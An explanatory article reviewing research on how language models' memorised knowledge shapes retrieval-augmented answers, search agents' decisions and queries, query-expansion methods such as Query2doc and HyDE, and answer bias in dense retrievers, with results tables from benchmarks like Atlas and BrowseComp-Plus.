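# How a model's internal knowledge shapes what it searches for, which sources it accepts and what it concludes

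## Retrieved documents, model memory and the index-swap test

Large language models can answer a factual question using what they learned in training or documents they retrieve. Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge, or memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training produces. Retrieved documents come from a corpus, a collection that a search component looks through while the model works on the question. Answers read much the same whichever source they come from, but the difference matters to the people who run these systems because anyone can edit a document, while a fact stored in the weights has no text to edit.

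When asked "Who is the President of Peru?", a model with no search tool or documents has to answer closed-book, from parametric knowledge alone, and will probably name whoever held the office in its training data. A system with a corpus adds a retriever, which scores documents against a query and returns the best-scoring ones. If the corpus is a copy of Wikipedia from December 2016, a good retriever finds pages naming Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. In a copy from December 2018, it finds pages naming Martín Vizcarra, who took over in March of that year. The model reads those pages before answering, and the name it gives depends on the corpus if it follows them and otherwise on when its training data ended.

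### One retrieval, one answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used that question about Peru in an early test of which it would be. Their system, RAG for short, worked on a Wikipedia copy that they had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second network did the same with the user's question. The retriever ranked passages by how well the two vectors matched. A language model called BART, with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with each of the top few passages. The probability of an answer was a weighted sum:

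$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* a passage and *y* the answer. The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from BART. Memory enters mainly through the second factor, because BART's weights shape the text it generates from a passage. Such a system is a fixed pipeline that sends the user's question to the retriever once, as typed, and always conditions the answer on the retrieved passages.

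The index consists of the stored passages and their vectors. During training, Lewis and colleagues adjusted BART and the network that encodes questions but kept the passage encoder fixed. They could therefore replace the index with one built from another year's Wikipedia without retraining the model.

### Swapping the index

The index-swap test changes the corpus, leaves the model as it is, and checks whether the answers change to match. Lewis and colleagues built an index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and compared it with their main one from December 2018. They asked "Who is {position}?" for 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for the 2018 leaders with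 the 2016 index.

Four percent of the 82 questions is about three answers. The 12% is harder to interpret because a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions former office holders, so some of those outdated answers may have come from the documents and others from BART's memory. Lewis and colleagues did not report a closed-book score on the same questions, which would distinguish the two sources.

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) added that control and ran a larger test in *Atlas*. They tested on 806 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned (trained further) their 11-billion-parameter system, Atlas, on 248 other such questions with one year's answers, then gave it a Wikipedia index from either year. They also fine-tuned T5, a language model of the same size, to answer closed-book.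 The scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Year of the fine-tuning answers | Year of the index | Atlas, 2017 answers | Atlas, 2020 answers | Closed-book T5, 2017 answers | Closed-book T5, 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

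Atlas, trained to give 2017 answers, gave 2020 answers 53.1% of the time once it had a 2020 index. Training it on 2020 answers and then giving it a 2017 index worked almost as well. Training still affected the results. For either target year, Atlas scored seven to eight points lower when it was fine-tuned on answers from the other year. With the 2020 index, it gave the outdated answer in 10.2% of cases after training on 2017 answers, against 3.5% after training on 2020 answers. Both runs used the same documents, so the difference must come from the model's weights.

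The closed-book results also limit what the test can establish. T5 never scored above 12.1% without documents, and it got almost no 2020 answers right, which Izacard and colleagues attribute to training data that predated that year. The documents therefore had little or no memory to override on most of these questions. The swap shows that a model follows its corpus when its memory contains almost nothing relevant, which is an easier case than when it already has a confident answer.

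Even these early systems relied partly on memory. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, RAG gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. Lewis and colleagues also had the system write quiz clues about Hemingway, and found that after the first word of a book title the output no longer depended on any particular passage. BART could complete the title *The Sun Also Rises* by itself. Izacard and colleagues read the passages behind 50 correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and in 28% of cases found nothing that obviously made the question easier. Lucky guesses will account for some of these cases, as each question had four options.

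### An editable store of facts

The swap result mattered because it suggested that the people in charge of a system could inspect and control its answers. Lewis and colleagues stressed that their index consisted of plain text, which made it "human-readable" and "human-writable". If the documents determine the answer, a person can find out why the system named Kuczynski by reading the passages it retrieved, and can correct the system by editing a page. A hospital could also restrict the system to an approved medical library, a use Lewis and colleagues had in mind when they suggested a medical index.

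Izacard and colleagues gave a small demonstration of this kind of control. They suspected that their corpus contained some questions from their exam benchmark, along with the answers. By comparing questions with retrieved passages, they estimated that 2.8% of the questions were in the corpus. When they filtered out the suspect passages and ran the model again, its score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. Doing the same for a model that relies on its weights would require finding the leaked questions in its training data and, strictly speaking, retraining it.

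Commercial search tools still offer that control. OpenAI lets developers restrict its web search to up to 100 domains, and its documentation gives the example of a question about the drug semaglutide with a list of five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. A developer who does this presumably expects the answer to rest on those sites. But the list limits only what the search tool returns and doesn't change what the model learned about semaglutide in training.

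### From the pipeline to the search agent

Early RAG systems typically retrieved once, using the question as given. According to *ITER* (2026), a study of retrieval for agents, systems such as WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT changed this by letting the model search while solving a problem and search again after reading the results. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, chooses what to open and decides when to stop.

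Microsoft and OpenAI still offer pipelines alongside agentic search. Microsoft sells a quick mode that sends the user's query straight to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, and an agentic mode in which a reasoning model manages the search. OpenAI has an older interface that always retrieves before it answers, and a newer one in which the model can choose not to search.

1. The model decides whether to search. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge". Making that choice already takes some estimate of what the model knows.
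2. If it searches, it writes a query. In Anthropic's example the model announces a search for when Claude Shannon was born and types "claude shannon birth date".
3. It receives a ranking. Here the retriever or search engine does the choosing, on the basis of the words the model supplied.
4. It opens pages, or does without. OpenAI's tool has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026), which describes an open training pipeline for research agents, uses the same trio, on the grounds that an agent limited to search works from incomplete snippets.
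5. It weighs what it has read, against other pages and against its own memory. Little of this is visible from outside. OpenAI notes that the sources a model consulted often outnumber the ones it cites.
6. It stops, or goes back to step 2 with a new query. Anthropic puts the usual number of searches at one to three for a single fact, and at ten or more for research that compares several things.

In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides every step in advance except the reading. In an agent, the model's weights directly affect every step but the third, which they affect indirectly through the query.

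### What the swap test took for granted

Lewis and colleagues could measure the effect of swapping the index because the retriever always received the same question. An agent writes its own query *q* from the question, its memory and whatever it has read so far, so the retriever scores passages by *p(z | q)* instead of *p(z | x)*. If an agent's memory has Vizcarra as president but the corpus has somebody else in office, the agent may search for "Martín Vizcarra", get pages about him and never see the right page, even if it is in the index.

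*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a cozy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside. The agent first searches for Ichiran, a familiar name that the user never mentioned. In the search records the paper analysed, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes expanded their queries in this way, drawing on internal knowledge or on loosely related names in the documents. GPT-5.5 more often dropped a failed guess and returned to the original clues.

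The swap test also needed questions that the model could not answer well alone. Such questions were easy to find in 2020 for a 400-million-parameter model, but they are much harder to find now. In experiments from 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents with no tools could answer up to 44.5% of the questions in a demanding web-search benchmark, given four attempts at each. When the agents could search, more than half of their queries started from their own reasoning rather than from anything they had retrieved.

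A model may also skip the search because it treats the answer as stable knowledge, in which case editing the corpus cannot affect its output. So an agent that keeps its old answer after a swap may never have searched, or it may have searched for the wrong thing, failed to open the decisive page, or read the page and rejected its content. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes by accuracy alone. They need a corpus they control and a record of which documents support which answer, and the open web provides neither.

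### BrowseComp-Plus

Many recent experiments use *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for this purpose. *BrowseComp-Plus* started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short, checkable answers that are deliberately hard to find. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, including an assistant professor in West Bengal and another person with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. No single page matches the whole description, so a searcher has to combine the clues.

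BrowseComp included answers but no documents. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that justified each clue and replacing inadequate pages. The team kept 830 of the original questions. To make the search difficult, they split the questions into simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results as distractors.

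The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the reasoning, and 2.9 gold documents, which contain the final answer. A gold document does not have to state the answer explicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is seven, a web page listing the seven papers counts.

A fixed corpus lets researchers put the same question to the same model under different conditions. GPT-4.1 answered 3.86% of the questions closed-book, 14.58% with a retriever that matches words, and 35.42% with a stronger one that compares vectors. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the labelled supporting documents, it answered 93.49%. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on the documents, much as Atlas's did. GPT-5 answered 26.18% closed-book and 70.12% with the stronger retriever and more than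 20 searches per question. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-5 and o3 had trained on BrowseComp. Whatever the reason for GPT-5's higher closed-book score, a correct answer from it is weaker evidence than one from GPT-4.1 that the corpus supplied the answer.

This corpus is tiny compared with the web. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) added general web text to bring it to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times its original size, and found that the broad differences between retrievers and between models remained. The benchmark was still in use in November 2026, when *CORE* (2026), a paper on managing what a research agent keeps in its context, used all 830 questions. *CORE* also used a newer variant that moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to an independently built corpus of 553 million documents.

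Nobody could check all 100,195 documents against all 830 questions, and Chen and colleagues accept that some unlabelled documents may contain relevant information. Researchers who delete or rewrite the labelled evidence to see whether an agent's conclusion changes may therefore leave the original fact intact in another document. If the agent still gives the original answer, it might have found the fact there, and only the record of what it retrieved can rule this out.

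## Deciding whether to search and what to search for

An agent's first decision is whether to search at all, and the model makes it using the same memory that the documents might correct.

A simple way to picture the decision is as a gate. The model has some confidence *c(x)* that it can answer question *x* unaided, and it searches when that confidence falls below a threshold:

$$\text{search if } c(x) < \tau$$

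Training and the developer's instructions set the threshold τ, though a commercial model may never compute such a number. A model can skip a search it needs because it is confident in a wrong answer, or run an unnecessary search because it is unsure of a right one. How often each mistake happens depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

### Skipped searches and needless ones

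*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured both mistakes in commercial models. The latest runs, from August 2026, cover GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 783 questions about facts from before its training ended, once without a search tool and once with up to two searches allowed. It rated its confidence from 0 to 1 each time.

Without the tool, the models' stated confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy, with an average gap of 0.08 to 0.14 between the two, depending on the model. With the tool, the gap grew to between 0.17 and 0.27 because the models became overconfident. Confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to run a first search than for judging whether that search has answered the question.

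Claude Haiku 4.5 searched when it didn't need to and skipped searches it needed. It searched on 681 of the 783 questions, although it had answered 243 of those 681 correctly without the tool. It answered the other 102 without searching and got 78.6% of them right, which leaves about 22 wrong. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on more questions, 176, and got 94.3% of them right, so it was better at deciding when to search.

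The needless searches did little harm. Haiku's searches corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong. Kale also reports that accuracy falls as the number of searches rises, and takes this as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can hurt. But models presumably search twice when a question is hard, so comparing answers to the same questions before and after searching is better evidence.

Skipped searches matter more when the facts have changed. Kale rewrote some of the questions in the present tense and kept 288 whose answers had changed since the models' training. The share of these questions on which the models searched ranged from 87.5% for GPT-5 mini to 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every answer given without a search was wrong, including all 36 from GPT-5 mini.

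### Wording, instructions and the threshold

Factors other than a model's confidence also affect whether it searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. One news question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others, so they appeared to be very good at recognizing what they didn't know.

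The models' decisions to search depended partly on how the question was worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it failed to act on the gap in its knowledge, usually by not searching. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with these time cues and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without them.

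Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it chose the option "not enough information", so it often didn't search even when it indicated that it lacked the information. The instructions may have contributed, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they did not know. GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction because of a coding error.

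The same version of GPT-5 mini searched on 1% of these familiar questions and 78% of Kale's 783 questions. Difficulty could explain the gap, since the model answered 99% of the familiar questions unaided but only 52% of Kale's. Wording could also explain it, because all of Kale's questions refer explicitly to a time. Adding dates to easy questions would separate the two explanations, but neither experiment did this.

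The threshold also varies between products. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) put the same 1,000 user prompts to several assistants. GPT searched the web on 14% of them and Claude on 83%. Two leading models are unlikely to differ that much in what they know, so most of the gap probably comes from how readily each developer sets its model to search. The share of prompts that trigger a search has also risen over time, so any measured rate will soon be out of date.

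Reasoning before acting can also affect whether a model checks what it remembers. In the failures that *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes, a coordinating model with its thinking step switched off often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which a model gave up a correct answer from memory because a search returned nothing.

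### Searching after the answer is already right

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of models' searches were unnecessary. For each question a model had handled correctly, they removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, and had it answer with what remained. They took the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct outcome as the number needed. Across six models, the average number needed was 0.364 per question, while the models had made 0.620, about 70% more.

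That figure relies on hindsight. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, searches, and finds that it was right, this measure counts the search as unnecessary, though most people would call it a sensible check. The measure also leaves out questions the model got wrong, where another search might have helped.

Xie and colleagues have stronger evidence that searching can do harm, from questions that have no answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. These made up half of their 1,188 test questions, and the correct response was to decline or point out the problem. Averaged over nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct refusals on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models declined less than 20% of the time when every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, and about 90% of the time or more when every document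 pointed to the problem. So searching can lead a model to answer a question that it would have correctly declined from memory.

Better calibration should reduce both mistakes, and researchers have begun to train for it. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trained a model to consider how uncertain it would be without further evidence. The trained model searched less than an earlier system, HiPRAG, when that uncertainty was low, and both searched often when it was high. The trained model's number of searches fell for questions that need one fact and rose for questions that need several.

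An agent's uncertainty also shows in the wording of its search queries. *Search Wisely* (2025) had four small search agents answer each question five times, and grouped the responses by the lowest probability the model gave to any token (a word or part of a word) in its search queries. Responses whose queries contained no low-probability token were more often correct. Differences in question difficulty would also produce this correlation, but it suggests that what a model knows affects how it words a query as well as whether it searches.

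### Putting a remembered answer into the query

Search engineers have used this influence deliberately. A short query may share few words with the document that answers it, so engineers add related terms to the query, which is called query expansion. Since 2022, they have often used a language model to write the extra text.

In Query2doc, which Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, introduced, a model receives the user's query *q*, the instruction "Write a passage that answers the given query" and four worked examples. It writes a passage *d′* from memory. For a keyword retriever, the new query is five copies of the old one followed by the passage:

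$$q^{+} = \text{concat}(\{q\} \times 5,\; d')$$

The copies of the query keep the longer passage from outweighing the user's own words. A retriever that compares vectors needs only one copy, with a separator between the query and the passage.

When asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*, the model wrote that Randy Newman sings "It's a Jungle Out There" and that the show had used it since its premiere in 2002. The singer and title are right, and those words retrieve the correct page. The song didn't become the theme until the second season, in 2003, but the mistake did no harm here because the question was about the singer.

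Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, had already proposed a version for vector retrievers, called HyDE, for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. The model writes *N* passages that answer the query. An encoder *f* turns each passage, and the query itself, into a vector, and HyDE averages them:

$$\hat{v}_q = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat{d}_k) + f(q)\right]$$

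The retriever then returns the real documents whose vectors best match this average. With a single generated passage, half the weight in the average goes to text the model wrote from memory.

Both methods improved retrieval on a standard set of web queries from 2019. The score, from 0 to 100, is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Query2doc raised the score of BM25, a keyword retriever, from 51.2 to 66.2. HyDE raised the score from 44.5 to 61.3 for a vector retriever that had not been trained on labelled examples. The gains were much smaller for retrievers that already had extensive training, and one of the strongest that Wang and colleagues tested went from 74.3 to 74.9.

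Query2doc scored 69.2 when GPT-4 wrote the passage but only 52.0 when a model of 1.3 billion parameters did, hardly better than no expansion. Larger models write better as well as knowing more, so either could explain the gain, but Wang and colleagues noticed that the small models' passages contained more factual errors. When they searched with the passage alone, the score fell to 48.7, below that of the original query.

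Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the passages could contain false details. They expected the encoder to filter these out, because a vector of limited size keeps a passage's general subject but loses many specifics. On this view, a passage doesn't have to be true as long as it resembles a relevant document.

### Did the passage already contain the evidence?

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, doubted that view. They suspected that expansion works mainly when the model already knows the evidence and copies it into the query, which makes finding the real document easy. They tested this on three fact-checking benchmarks, where a system receives a claim, has to find evidence, and then judges the claim:

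- FEVER, with 6,666 claims to check against 5.4 million Wikipedia documents
- SciFact, with 693 scientific claims and 5,183 paper abstracts
- AVeriTeC, with 3,563 claims of the kind that fact-checkers handle and 2.6 million web documents

Yoon and colleagues generated passages for both methods eight times with each of seven models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. For HyDE, they used one passage per claim.

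To test for leaked knowledge, they split each generated passage into sentences and discarded any that only repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each remaining sentence was entailed by each piece of gold evidence, which is the evidence that the benchmark's annotators had marked as relevant. Evidence entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the evidence is. They counted a claim as matched if at least one sentence was entailed.

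Matches were common, ranging from 27.6% of claims for Gemini with HyDE on SciFact to 83.5% for GPT-4o-mini with HyDE on FEVER. For example, to a claim that Donald and Melania Trump had tested positive for COVID-19, the generated passage added the date, the name of the president's physician and the hospital stay. To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers read 1,000 generated passages for AVeriTeC claims. They found matches in 50.8% of the Query2doc passages and 59.6% of the HyDE passages, close to the automatic figures.

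The GPT-4o-mini results below show recall at 5 for FEVER and SciFact, which is the percentage of the gold evidence that appears among the top five results. AVeriTeC's annotators wrote its evidence in their own words, so its rows show a score for similarity of wording (METEOR) instead.

| Benchmark and method | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched claims | Expansion, unmatched claims |
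|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| AVeriTeC, HyDE | 17.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| AVeriTeC, Query2doc | 17.8 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 17.4 |

In every row, expansion did better than the baseline on matched claims and worse on unmatched ones. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods helped consistently only where the model had reproduced gold evidence, and warn that expansion may do much less for new or obscure facts. The effect on the final verdicts was smaller. On FEVER, HyDE raised recall by 10.5 points but the F1 score for verdicts only from 53.1 to 55.6.

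However, the baseline covers all claims, while the last column covers only those for which the model failed to produce matching evidence. Those claims may be harder. Wikipedia has a lot about famous people and events, which makes claims about them easier to remember and look up. Ruling out this difference in difficulty would require the unexpanded retriever's score on the unmatched claims alone, which is in neither the main results nor the appendix.

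The published averages are consistent with leaked knowledge accounting for all of the benefit of expansion or for none of it. With HyDE on FEVER, 83.5% of claims matched, and overall recall without expansion was 26.8. With expansion, recall was 40 for matched claims and 23.4 for unmatched ones. If all the benefit depended on leaked knowledge, expansion did nothing for the unmatched claims, so they also started at 23.4 and the matched claims started at about 27.5. If none of it did, and expansion added the same 10.5 points to both groups, the matched claims started at about 29.5 and the unmatched ones at about 12.9. Both pairs of starting values give the overall baseline of 26.8.

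The other models' results also weaken the claim that expansion needs a match. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven models had higher recall on unmatched claims than the baseline had on all claims. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reached 30.4, against the baseline's 26.8. If unmatched claims are harder than average, expansion must have helped these models without any match. With Query2doc, however, all seven models had lower recall on unmatched claims than the baseline had on all claims, on both FEVER and SciFact.

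The study does show that the models frequently wrote the evidence into the query before retrieving anything. Yoon and colleagues did not trace any of the generated passages back to training data, and they make no causal claim about leakage. When a system finds the right document after putting the right answer into its query, this shows that the document can confirm what the model knew, but not that the system could have found an answer the model did not know.

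Their examples also include a passage that the model got wrong. One claim was about a vote to raise taxes by Nate McMurray, town supervisor of Grand Island, which the claim placed in Nebraska. The model wrote that McMurray was a former councilman of Grand Island, New York, and that there was no evidence he had ever been the supervisor. But the gold evidence describes a budget hearing that Supervisor McMurray closed in November 2018. The search for evidence about what he did as supervisor then used the model's incorrect passage.

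### Where an agent's search words come from

Query2doc and HyDE add the model's answer to the query by design. Agents follow no such rule, so researchers have to work out where the words in an agent's queries come from. *LiveBrowseComp* traced more than half of its agents' queries to the agents' own reasoning. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual words in 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a research search service, between June and December 2025.

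They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions. For each pair of consecutive queries in a session, they listed the words in the second query that were missing from the first, ignoring common words such as "the". They then checked how many of those new words appeared in documents that the service had already returned:

$$\text{CTAR}_k = \frac{|\text{New}(q_{k+1}, q_k) \cap C_k|}{|\text{New}(q_{k+1}, q_k)|}$$

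Here CTAR stands for context-driven term adoption rate, New(*q*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *q*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the set of new words, and *C*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of words in the earlier results. The logs contained only the queries, but the service searches a fixed copy of the web, so Ning and colleagues could recover the documents by rerunning the queries.

On average, 54.35% of the new words in the agent's queries were traceable to some earlier result, and 48.54% to the most recent one. The rate was 78.35% when the agent narrowed its query, 69.59% when it moved to another side of the topic, 52.95% when it broadened the query and 20.92% when it mostly repeated it.

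At least part of the remaining 45.65% has explanations other than memory. A pair of queries with no new words scores zero, which lowers the average, and near-repeats made up almost a third of all steps. The average for the other three kinds of step is about 70%. The method also requires an exact match, so if an agent reads "physician" and types "doctor", the word doesn't count. Some words will also have come from the user's request or the agent's instructions, neither of which the service records.

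The opposite error is just as likely. A word can appear in an earlier document without the agent having taken it from there, especially when the documents are long. If an agent already believes that a certain person runs a company, searches for the company, and gets a page that mentions that person, the name counts as traceable when the agent uses it in the next query. Ning and colleagues therefore describe the rate as a measure of overlap, not of cause.

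It also leaves out each session's first query, which has no earlier results to draw on. In 47.77% of sessions, the first query was the only one. The first query is also the one that memory can influence the most, since the agent otherwise has only the request and its instructions to work from.

### How an outdated belief hides the new page

Bad queries are a common reason for wrong answers. In Kale, annotators examined cases where a model searched but still answered incorrectly. For questions about older facts, they blamed the query in about half the cases or more, depending on the model. One question asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

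Kale also tested whether models did better when a simple program searched for them than when they decided whether to search and what to type. The program ran a Google search for each of the 288 questions about recent changes and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.9% for GPT-5 and from 60.8% to 85.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The program used a different search engine and always searched, so the gain can't be attributed to better queries alone.

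An outdated belief can lead an agent to search for the wrong person. In an invented example, Anna Lindqvist was chief executive of Brackwell Ferries until the end of 2025, when Omar Haddad took over. A user asks an agent whose training data ended in 2024 how much the company's chief executive earns. The agent searches because it lacks a current salary figure, but it assumes Lindqvist is still chief executive and types "Anna Lindqvist Brackwell Ferries salary".

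Suppose that the retriever gives a page 3 points for each rare word it shares with the query ("Lindqvist" and "Brackwell") and 1 point for each common one ("Anna", "Ferries" and "salary"), and returns the five best pages. The corpus contains these:

| Page | Words shared with the query | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six reports on Lindqvist's salary, 2019 to 2024 | All five | 9 each |
| Announcement that Haddad is replacing Lindqvist | All except "salary" | 8 |
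| Report on Haddad's salary, 2026 | "Brackwell", "Ferries", "salary" | 5 |

The agent receives five of the six old reports. Each describes Lindqvist as chief executive, which matches the agent's internal knowledge, so it has little reason to search again. It gives Lindqvist's salary and cites a genuine document that supports the figure. The owner of the corpus had added the announcement and the new report, but neither reached the agent.

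In this example the agent decided to look up the salary but not the chief executive's name, because the user never asked who the chief executive was. If the agent had searched for "Brackwell Ferries chief executive salary 2026", with each of the added words worth 1 point, the report on Haddad would have scored 8 and ranked first, ahead of the old reports, which scored 7.

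## How retrievers rank documents by answers they already know

In the Brackwell Ferries example, the agent missed the new pages because it put an outdated name in its query. Even with a neutral query, a retriever can rank the right page too low, because many retrievers contain a language model that has itself memorized facts.

### Where a retriever's memory comes from

BM25, the keyword retriever, has learned no facts. Retrievers that compare vectors are called dense retrievers, and the one that Lewis and colleagues used is DPR. Its two networks, one for passages and one for questions, both began as copies of BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. DPR measures the similarity between a passage's vector *d*(*z*) and a question's vector *q*(*x*) by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

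$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes training that raises the similarity between a query and a relevant passage and lowers it for irrelevant passages, including some that are easy to mistake for relevant ones.

This procedure allows the query's vector to lean towards a particular answer. BERT could complete many factual sentences before its retrieval training began. That training used quiz and search questions, and the passages it treated as relevant contained the answers. A query vector that leans towards the right answer will be closer to those passages, so the training may strengthen that tendency.

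Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, concluded that retrieval training changes how DPR stores knowledge but probably not how much it stores, and that DPR has trouble retrieving facts the encoder never learned. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated their analysis and agreed that pretraining mostly determines what DPR can retrieve, but found that the conclusions depend on the retriever's design and the task. Researchers have also measured lower recall in a corpus of invented names, which fits with the idea that retrieval depends on what the encoder has learned.

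If so, a gap in the encoder's knowledge can hide a document. Facts the encoder does know may also hide documents, by drawing the search towards one answer at the expense of others. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tests eight dense retrievers for this effect, which it calls search-by-answer bias.

### Testing for search-by-answer bias

One question Avigad and colleagues used is "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" The familiar answer is India. They chose an alternative, Bulgaria, at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind.

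They first measured how strongly the retriever's own language model favours India. They gave it the sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of ___", with no passage to read, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

These probabilities come from the retrieval-trained encoder with the original language model's word-predicting layer attached. If India had a probability of 20% and Bulgaria 0.2%, the knowledge score *x* would be log 100, or about 4.6.

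They then gave the retriever the question and two short passages, and subtracted one passage's retrieval score from the other's:

$$y = s(\text{question, passage with India}) - s(\text{question, passage with Bulgaria})$$

A positive *y* means that the passage with the familiar answer ranks higher. Avigad and colleagues used two kinds of passage pair.

| Pair | Passage with the familiar answer | Passage with the alternative | How often the familiar answer should win without bias |
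|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India." | "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria." | 50% |
| Conflict | "Mukul Roy died in India." | "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria." | 0% |

The sentence about Bulgaria is false, but it addresses the question. A retriever should find passages about Roy's citizenship and let the reader decide which to believe. In the conflict pair, the sentence about India doesn't mention citizenship, so a retriever could rank it higher only because it contains the familiar answer.

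For each retriever, Avigad and colleagues ran 1,000 such examples, built from a public collection of facts. They calculated the correlation between *x* and *y*, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise in perfect step. Spider-NQ and Spider-Trivia in the table are versions of the retriever Spider trained further on search questions and quiz questions, respectively.

| Retriever | Answer-only: correlation | Answer-only: familiar answer ranks higher | Conflict: correlation | Conflict: familiar answer ranks higher |
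|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

Every correlation is positive, but none is very strong. A correlation of 0.52 means the knowledge score accounts for about 27% of the variation in *y*, and a correlation of 0.13 means it accounts for less than 2%. The larger Qwen3 retriever ranked the passage with the familiar answer but the wrong relation higher in 65% of conflict pairs, rising to 75% in the half of its examples with the highest knowledge scores.

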